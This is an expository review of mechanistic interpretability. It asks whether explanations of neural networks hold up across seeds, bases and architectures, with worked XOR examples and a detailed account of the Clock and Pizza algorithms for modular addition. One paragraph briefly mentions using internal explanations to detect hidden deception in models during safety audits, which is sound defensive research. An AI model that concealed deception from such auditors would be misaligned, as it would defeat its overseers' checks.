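# Do mechanistic explanations of neural networks survive changes of encoding, basis, seed and architecture?

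## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and which choices are arbitrary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose the final weights, so a trained network may do its task well by a method that nobody chose or knows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method by examining the weights and the numbers passed between layers. The field took its present form in studies of image classifiers around 2020, and researchers have since extended it to language models.

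Mechanistic explanations depend on choices that could have been made differently. The person who trains the network chooses how to encode the inputs, how large to make the network, and which random seed to use. The person who explains it, often someone else, chooses which internal quantities to measure and on which examples. Researchers disagree about how much of an explanation would still hold under other choices, and about how much of it needs to hold.

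### An algorithm and its location

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where": an algorithm simple enough for a person to follow, and a map that ties each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network. Exclusive or (XOR) is a convenient small case. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units, that is, units between input and output, can compute it:

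h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂, with the answer 1 if y is above one half and 0 otherwise.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU, the function max(0, ·), replaces negative numbers with zero. One explanation of this network is that it computes whether at least one bit is on (OR) and whether both are on (AND), then outputs 1 when OR is true and AND is false. The map assigns OR to h₁ and AND to h₂, with zero meaning false and any positive value meaning true.

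Méloux and colleagues require such a map to be consistent. Running part of the network and then translating its internal numbers into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm. The map above passes this test on all four inputs. The definition allows more than one explanation to pass, and in small trained networks several incompatible ones do.

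### The working vocabulary

The values that h₁ and h₂ take on a given input are their *activations*, and together they form a vector. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units in a layer, such as h₁ − 2h₂. In the XOR network, this direction separates the inputs whose correct output is 1 from those whose correct output is 0, which no threshold on h₁ or h₂ alone can do.

A *feature* is, roughly, a meaningful direction. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, after long study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They had found units that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which is one reason to study combinations of units as well as single units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey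 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the network does about that concept.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and their connections that is supposed to produce some behaviour. In InceptionV1, simple curve detectors feed more sophisticated ones, and Olah and colleagues could read from the weights how the later units detect a tangent at each point along a curve. In language models the parts are often larger, such as attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when the researcher removes or replaces everything else.

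Researchers test whether a part matters by interfering with it. *Ablation* overwrites the part's activation with a constant, usually zero or the activation's average value. Holding h₂ at zero makes the XOR network output 1 on the input (1, 1), so it computes OR instead.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. Denoising copies activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, to find the patch that restores the right behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, to find the patch that breaks it.

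The same operation can be used in a more demanding way, to test a candidate algorithm. The researcher takes the part of the network that supposedly carries one of the algorithm's variables, replaces its value on one input with its value on another, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The proportion of swaps where the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). In the XOR network, swaps can produce six combinations of h₁ and h₂, and the output matches "OR and not AND" on all six, so the IIA is 1.

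A *linear probe* is a separate linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable off the activations. A probe can recover the XOR of the two bits from the hidden units, though not from the raw inputs. It can't reliably recover x₁, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations, so even the best probe classifies only three of the four inputs correctly. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the variable. If we add a third hidden unit that copies x₁ and give it an outgoing weight of zero, a probe can read x₁ perfectly even though the network makes no use of it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses, which interventions then have to test.

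### Three kinds of arbitrary choice

Some changes to a network, such as swapping h₁ and h₂ along with the weights attached to them, leave its output the same on every input. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering the units in a layer can turn any trained network into many equivalent ones. Trott (2025) makes the corresponding point about attention heads in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, since their numbering within a layer is arbitrary in the standard design.

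Rotations can be just as harmless, depending on where they are applied. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees after the ReLU step and rotate the output weights to match, every score y stays the same. But the second coordinate is now proportional to h₁ + h₂, which is positive whether one bit is on or both, so it can no longer be read as "positive means AND". If we apply the same rotation before the ReLU instead, the score on (0, 0) rises from 0 to 1.5 and the network gets that input wrong. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the individual units from other directions. Barez and colleagues note that the residual stream, the main channel between the layers of a language model, contains no such operation.

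A conclusion that changes under a transformation that preserves the network's function is an artefact of how the network is written down. An example is "the second coordinate is positive only when both bits are on". The conclusion "a linear probe can read the answer from this layer" is not such an artefact, because a probe does equally well before and after the rotation.

Matters are different when the choice affects training. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its training data. Change the seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights), the width, the architecture or the form in which inputs arrive, and training will in general produce a different network. It may well use a different method. Here is another network that computes XOR:

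h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

One network computes XOR by checking for "the first bit without the second" and "the second without the first", then adding the results. Another uses hidden units that compute OR and AND. No reordering or rotation of the first network's hidden units turns it into the second, because the first network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) different hidden activations and the second gives them the same ones. The encoding of the inputs can matter even more. If each of the four possible pairs of bits had its own input line, a network could add the lines for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and would need no hidden units.

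In these cases a changed conclusion reflects a real difference between networks. Each explanation may be correct about its own network, but it doesn't generalize to the rest. Trott observes that most interpretability researchers aim to make general claims but have no settled account of which population of models a given study samples. Someone who only wants to understand one deployed model doesn't need such an account.

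The analyst's own choices come into play once the network is fixed. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of parts S on an input x as

M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with the activations of S replaced by reference values),

where f is the network and M is a score computed from its output. The analyst has to supply the parts, the score, the reference values and the inputs. All of these can matter even for two hidden units. Return to the OR-and-AND network and ask which unit is responsible for the answer 1 on (1, 0). With (1, 1) as the contrasting input, copying h₂ across restores the answer and copying h₁ does not. With (0, 0) as the contrasting input it is the other way round. The choice of score matters too: copying h₁ from (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) moves y from 0 to −1 but leaves the answer at 0, so h₁ has an effect by one measure and none by the other.

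The same thing happens in large models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretability results. The analyst's other choices include the labels for a probe and the dictionary of directions into which a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, breaks down the activations. The autoencoder has its own random seed, which is easy to confuse with the seed of the network under study.

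When two such analyses disagree, the difference must come from the analyses, because the network is the same. Sometimes they answer different, unstated questions. In the XOR case, h₁ distinguishes one active bit from none and h₂ distinguishes two from one, so the analyses do not conflict once their questions are stated. If the disagreement cannot be resolved this way, the analysis is under-determined, meaning that the evidence does not favour one conclusion over the other. A paper that reports only one of them then overstates what the evidence shows.

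Barez and colleagues list detecting hidden deception among the tasks that call for mechanistic methods. A safety auditor who clears a model based on evidence from its internals needs to know that another reasonable metric or set of prompts would not have reversed the verdict. If the developer then retrains the model from a new seed, the auditor also needs to know whether the old explanation still applies.

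### The universality hypothesis

How far an explanation carries over from one trained network to another is partly an empirical question. Li and colleagues studied this in 2015 under the name "convergent learning". They trained four image classifiers of the same design from four random starting points. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent, and the researchers asked whether they had done so using the same features.

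Since the order of units is arbitrary, Li and colleagues first had to pair up units from different networks. They recorded each unit's activations over a large set of images and matched the units by correlation. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst around 0.3, so some features turned up reliably and others seemed peculiar to one network. The researchers also found groups of units that covered much the same small subspace in different networks but divided it up differently. For example, one network might use six units for faces where another uses five. One-to-one matching would then leave one unit unpaired and exaggerate the difference between the networks.

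Olah and colleagues proposed universality as the last of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of image classifier. They described this evidence as anecdotal, and they were wary of relying on correlation instead of closer study, since a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly without being the same feature. They thought that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

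Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) later divided the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same internal representations, down to the particular features and circuits. Weak universality requires only that they learn the same algorithm or general principles, and allows them to represent the quantities involved differently. The researchers found that small networks trained on a family of algebra problems used the same general algorithm, but the components each network used to carry it out varied with the seed. They took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, reaches the same conclusion, citing the same experiments.

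Support for the strong form comes mostly from comparisons of whole layers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects findings that representations can be similar across seeds, widths and architectures, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) objects that alignment may be only partial, with some systems sharing some of their representations, and that the universalist view seems to treat every remaining difference as noise. Barez and colleagues judge the strong form the less well supported of the two, partly because recent studies have found the similarity results to be fragile. Even a robust similarity score would not show that two networks use the same algorithm, since they can hold much the same information in a layer and use it differently.

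*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes four ways in which two networks may agree. They may agree in their input-output behaviour, in the computational steps they take, in the information their layers contain, or in what their individual components do. The two XOR networks agree in behaviour, but whether they also agree in their steps depends on how finely we describe a step. At a coarse enough level of description, both build two detectors and combine the results with fixed weights. The weak form of universality has the same problem, because it needs a way to decide when two descriptions refer to the same algorithm. The dispute over networks that learn modular addition is largely about how to decide this.

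## Modular addition: the Clock, the Pizza and other reported algorithms

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual, then subtracting p if the total is p or more. On a clock, where p = 12, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Interpretability researchers like the task because it has only p² possible inputs, so they can check a proposed explanation against every one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks of nearly the same design, trained on the same sums, learn different algorithms, which is an apparent counterexample to universality.

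The networks receive a and b as symbols, and the input doesn't encode that 8 comes after 7. Some designs give each symbol its own input, connected directly to the hidden units, while others first represent it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The network then computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1 and outputs the c with the highest logit.

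### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention heads followed by 512 ReLU units, and it was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized those, but it began to get the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

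The network's embeddings turned out to place the numbers round a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The whole number k is the *frequency*: how many times the numbers wind round the circle between 0 and p. Adding modulo p then amounts to adding angles, since a full turn changes nothing. The network can find the coordinates of the summed angle by multiplying the coordinates of the separate ones:

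cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The last layer multiplies these two quantities by the fixed weights cos wc and sin wc and adds the results, which gives the logit for c:

cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The logit is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock. On an ordinary clock face (p = 12, k = 1), each number is 30° from the next, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle of 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours 1 and 3 are cos 30°, or 0.87.

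With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer, and the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than they do. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their logits, which widens the gap. Each circle puts different wrong answers next to the right one, so only the right one scores highly on all five.

The evidence for this account comes from fitting and ablation. A sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything except the five cut its loss, the error measure used in training, by 70 per cent. But these results only concern the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, and don't show how units that can only add and cut off negative values multiply.

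### The Pizza

Attention is one possible source of the multiplication. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at different positions, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the inputs, so their products can contain terms such as cos wa cos wb. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared two networks with p = 59. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. Model A had the same layers but constant attention weights, so before the ReLU layer it could only add the two embeddings. Both networks learned circles and got every sum right.

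Half the sum of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which lies inside the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

So the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle that the Clock computes. When the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative, the midpoint is on the same line but on the far side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like opposite pairs of pizza slices.

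Doubling the angle picks out the line, because two points on opposite sides of the centre differ by 180° and doubling turns that into a full turn. ReLU units can do the doubling approximately. Two of them make an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and absolute values give

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. The reason is that cos 2t is exactly (|cos t| − |sin t|)(|cos t| + |sin t|), and the second bracket always lies between 1 and 1.41. Write (X, Y) for the midpoint. Then

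|X| − |Y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

(|X + Y| − |X − Y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)).

The second line is the first with the axes turned by 45°. The last layer then does what it does in the Clock, and the logit for c comes out as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is 0.87 from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2. The absolute values are less exact. They give the point (0.32, 0.61), at about 63°, which is still closer to the angle for 2 than to the angle for any other number.

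The Pizza's extra factor makes it fail when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 sit at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every logit is zero. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9, so no later layer can tell these three pairs apart using this circle alone, although the right answers are 8, 10 and 0. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have such small logits that a little noise can change the answer.

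### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to classify networks automatically. One, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. If a network's output depends only on the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are equal, so the Pizza scores 1. For the Clock formula on a single circle, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero.

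*Distance irrelevance* measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of the logit among such pairs, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the logit depends almost entirely on the difference, as the Pizza's factor predicts.

| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (standard attention) |
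|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

In a further test, Zhong and colleagues cut Model A's embeddings down to a single circle and compared all 205,379 resulting logits with each formula. The Pizza formula explained 99.18 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 75.41 per cent, and two other circles gave almost the same figures. The formulas overlap so much that the Clock figure is no evidence for a Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that Clock terms explained 81 per cent of their variance.

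There is therefore strong evidence that Model A isn't a Clock, but weaker evidence that Model B is one. The case for Model B rests mainly on the absence of the Pizza's signature, and its gradient symmetricity is 33 per cent, where the bare formula predicts zero. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two models run the same algorithm.

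### How the circles correct each other

With only one circle kept, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent. The circles complement each other because inputs that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Model A's three main frequencies were 3, 17 and 44. When two numbers differ by 10, the Pizza's factor is 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17, so that circle can determine the answer almost alone. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies.

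Model A also contained a more specific remedy. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency, on which numbers that are opposite on the main circle land close together. On the 12-hour clock, doubling the frequency puts 1 and 7 both at 60°. The companion's contribution to the logit for c is

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w still belongs to the main circle. For 1 and 7 the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so the companion gives its full support to the right answer, 8, exactly where the main circle gives none. For two equal inputs the sign reverses and the companion argues against the right answer, which does no harm as long as the main circle outweighs it.

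By the end of training, removing all three of these companions lowered Model A's accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 91.4 per cent for three circles alone unless smaller components of the embedding also help. In another constant-attention network, examined after 600 passes through the data, removing one such companion lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weak spots, and that *weight decay*, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, later removes them.

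### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

The formula with four absolute values shows that ReLU units can double an angle, but trained networks use more units than the formula needs. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 hidden units for a single circle. They confirmed what these units did by fitting a curve to the units' combined output, but the fit does not explain why those particular weights work.

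Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the pattern in the weights. They trained constant-attention transformers with p = 59 and looked at each ReLU unit's *phase* φ, the angle that fixes the direction in which the unit measures the midpoint. In the weights leading from the unit to the logits, the phase was almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the units serving one circle were also spread fairly evenly round it. Adding up the contributions of such units approximates an integral over a full turn:

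∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each unit acts as one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The four absolute values are the same sum with only eight units, spaced 45° apart. The doubling becomes more accurate with more units and is exact in the limit.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. They also calculated an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The bound was loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but a bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something about the weights, which a table of inputs and outputs would not.

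The pattern is common across seeds but not universal. Of 151 networks that differed only in their seed, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched units out of 512. Of those 100 networks, 78 followed the doubled-phase rule closely for every main frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases.

Constant attention should produce a Pizza, but Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted the final logits of their main network better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. They traced the difference to a typical unit's weak response to twice its main frequency. This response added a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), the same correction that Model A's companion circles made. When they counted only the part of the ReLU that acts as an absolute value, the Pizza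 formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 85 per cent.

The total looks like a Clock because the correction makes the logits depend much less on the distance between the inputs. The Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| varies between 0 and 1, but subtracting 0.42 cos(w(a − b)) from it leaves a value between 0.42 and 0.72. A network can therefore compute like a Pizza and have outputs like a Clock's, and an analyst who looked only at the logits would misclassify it. The correction may have survived here because Yip and colleagues used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues (0.01 against 2), though neither group tested this.

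### Attention and width

Models A and B are the two ends of a scale that Zhong and colleagues defined with an *attention rate* α. They replaced each head's attention weights M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J gives every position a weight of 1, so attention is ordinary at α = 1 and constant at α = 0. They trained many one-layer transformers with α drawn at random between 0 and 1, first at width 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512.

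Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates learned Pizzas and those with high rates learned Clocks, with a fairly sharp change from one to the other. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, and the boundary was close to a straight line. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight is a single number at any width. If so, a wide enough network should learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention. To check, they trained transformers of width 1,024 and, after several tries, got a Pizza with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This result shows that such networks exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

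Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. A network can also switch from one algorithm to the other during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded.

The boundary between Pizzas and Clocks depends on the analyst's choice of cut-off. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance of 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clocks, but they used a cut-off of 0.6 to locate the change. A high value doesn't prove that a network is a Clock. Distance irrelevance was also generally very high in networks with one hidden layer and no attention that joined the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them. The circular networks of this kind produced logits that resembled the Clock's but didn't match them, and Zhong and colleagues left them unexplained.

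### The networks that were filtered out

All the results about the boundary come from networks that Zhong and colleagues counted as circular, which required a *circularity* score of at least 99.5 per cent. To compute the score, they took the embeddings' first four principal components (the four directions in which the embeddings vary most), measured how closely the values along each one followed a single cosine wave, and averaged the four results.

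Of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34.31 per cent passed, compared with 9.95 per cent for two layers, 11.55 per cent for three and 6.08 per cent for four. Most of the networks that had learned the task therefore fell outside the comparison between Clock and Pizza. The embeddings of some of these networks lay along a line, and those of others traced looping curves in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to future work.

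Some of the excluded networks may not run a third algorithm, because the filter is strict and tests one direction at a time. If two circles are equally large, the principal components can mix their coordinates, so that each direction follows a blend of two waves. The network would then fail the test despite containing two perfect circles. It is unknown how many of the excluded networks are like this.

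Later work often drops the qualification. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the two-dimensional circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition and includes Zhong and colleagues among its sources. Their study supports the narrower claim that the Clock and the Pizza account for most of what one sees when the embeddings are circular.

### What selects a solution

Factors other than architecture could also determine which solution a network learns. Sager and colleagues varied the *learning rule*, which covers both how error is assigned to each unit and how the optimizer turns those assignments into weight changes. They trained networks with two layers of 256 hidden units on addition modulo 31. Some rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient, led only to memorization. Every rule that led to generalization produced a frequency-based computation,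 with a distance irrelevance above 0.97.

The learning rule did change how many units the solution used. With a standard optimizer, it used about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues gave every unit a learning signal of equal size, the number rose to 254, while accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. They conclude that the learning rule determines the size of the circuit but does not change the algorithm.

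That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, their networks received the two inputs side by side instead of added together. Zhong and colleagues had already seen very high distance irrelevance with that arrangement, so a Pizza was perhaps never likely. Second, "the same algorithm" is a loose description. The Clock's terms explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the logits under the standard rule and 42 per cent with equalized signals, although the fitted terms alone were enough to classify every unseen sum correctly.

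Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, considered every network of a given design that fits the training sums by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. They proved that as the modulus grows, even the worst of these networks gets almost all the unseen sums right. High accuracy on unseen sums therefore doesn't narrow down which of these solutions a network has found.

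Even the seed doesn't fully determine the outcome. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, and repeated each run with the same seed and data but a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 cases it changed whether the network generalized, defined as reaching 70 per cent accuracy on unseen sums. Switching between two kinds of processor did the same in 19 of 100 cases. The overall success rate barely moved, from 74 to 81 networks out of 300 in the first comparison and from 86 to 85 out of 100 in the second. Even the networks that generalized did not arrange their embeddings in a clean circle, so they would have been poor candidates for either the Clock or the Pizza. Ootani did not test whether rounding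 errors can also switch a larger network from a Clock to a Pizza.

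## Modular addition: the argument that the algorithms are one

In 2025 two overlapping groups of researchers argued that Model A and Model B run the same algorithm after all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template general enough to cover the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared the geometry of the hidden layers and found that Model B, the supposed Clock, resembles a Pizza. Their case is strongest for the first hidden layer, which Zhong and colleagues did not measure directly.

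### The simple-neuron model

The argument starts from what a hidden unit receives before the ReLU, its *preactivation*. McCracken and colleagues model this as one wave in a plus one wave in b, both with the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The unit's weights to the logits follow a third wave, cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). A unit that responds most to a = 3 and b = 5 therefore adds most to the logit for 8. They call such a unit a *simple neuron*. When its two input phases are equal, the output phase is twice the input phase, which is the rule Yip and colleagues had found.

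Simple neurons with different frequencies look different when we plot them against a = 0, 1, 2, ..., but the difference disappears if we reorder the inputs. For example, with p = 59 and frequency 17, increasing a by 7 advances the wave by 17 × 7/59 = 119/59 turns, or two full turns plus 1/59. The values at 0, 7, 14, 21, ... therefore trace a wave of frequency 1. This *remapping* doesn't change the task, because the network receives the numbers as symbols with no built-in order, and renaming them this way preserves addition, since 7a + 7b = 7(a + b). McCracken and colleagues remapped one unit from Model A, one from Model B and one from a network without attention, and all three showed the same curve.

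### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem replaces a sum modulo a large number with sums modulo its factors, provided the factors have no common divisor greater than 1. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be found from the sums modulo 7 and 13. Modulo 7 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, and modulo 13 it is 11 + 12 = 23, or 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10, so 50 + 51 is 10 modulo 91.

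Numbers with the same remainder form a *coset*. A wave whose frequency shares a factor with the modulus can pick out a coset exactly. With p = 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so a unit that peaks at 0 responds equally to 6, 12, 18 and so on. With p = 67, which is prime, numbers six apart differ in phase by 1/67 of a turn. The unit then responds almost as strongly to 6 and 61 as to 0, a little less to 12 and 55, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*.

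In their template, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem* (aCRT), the network uses a few frequencies, and the units at each frequency respond to different approximate cosets. The last layer adds up their support for each answer, which singles out the right one, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues at first expected the networks to use the exact theorem. Networks trained with p = 66 did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus. But networks with composite moduli often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't, and units behaved alike whichever kind of frequency they used. The researchers conjecture that the template extends to other algebraic tasks, citing coset circuits that another team found in networks that compose permutations.

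A few frequencies are enough. Suppose the logit for c is the sum of m terms cos(w(a + b − c)), with the frequencies drawn at random, so that the right answer scores m. The theorem says that, with probability at least q, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 59, q = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 3.22 = 11.37 and the denominator is 2.45, so m must exceed 4.65. Five frequencies are therefore enough, and with five the right answer leads by more than 0.5 out of 5. A modulus a thousand times larger would require only eleven frequencies.

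The proof is partly heuristic. It gives every frequency the same strength and replaces each cosine with a parabola, which McCracken and colleagues concede is a bad approximation far from the peak. The final formula also includes a conservative simplification. Without it, the estimated risk of failure with five frequencies is about 1.6 per cent, and four frequencies would be enough to meet the 90 per cent target.

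In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus p, as predicted, for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers and 4,999 in networks without attention. The prediction doesn't cover networks with a single hidden layer and a separate input line for each number, which learn about p/2 frequencies. It also can't be used to distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, since both add up cosines of several frequencies.

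Something like the template also appears outside toy networks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 by computing the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10, among other moduli, in parallel. Some of these moduli share factors, which the exact theorem does not allow. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) locates the computation in 28 neurons, which also handle months and weekdays, and notes that the parallel parts determine the answer only in combination. Goodfire's researchers could change the month the model named by pushing its activations along the circles, but the push had to be many times stronger than the model's own activations.

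### Fits across width and depth

McCracken and colleagues tested the simple-neuron model by fitting waves to preactivations. They trained 500 one-hidden-layer networks of each design at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 units. Some units in the narrower networks carried a second frequency, but this became rarer as width increased, so a single frequency fitted better. In very wide networks, a few units learned half-frequencies, which earlier theories had not allowed for.

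They then varied the depth from one hidden layer to four, with ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and replaced the units with the waves fitted to them. In networks without attention, sums of simple waves could replace the units in every layer, and the networks still answered every addition problem correctly over much of the range of settings.

In transformers, the simple model fits well only in the first hidden layer. Many later units also contain second-order terms such as cos(w(a + b)), which expands into cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. No sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can equal this, so McCracken and colleagues had to add such terms to their fits for the second, third and fourth layers. With the best training settings, nearly all second-layer units in a two-layer transformer were still first-order, but few settings produced this result.

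These are the products the Clock needs, so its arithmetic does occur in trained transformers. The dispute is about where it occurs. Zhong and colleagues place it in the attention layer, before any ReLU, whereas the new account places it mostly after the first ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both designs have Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits.

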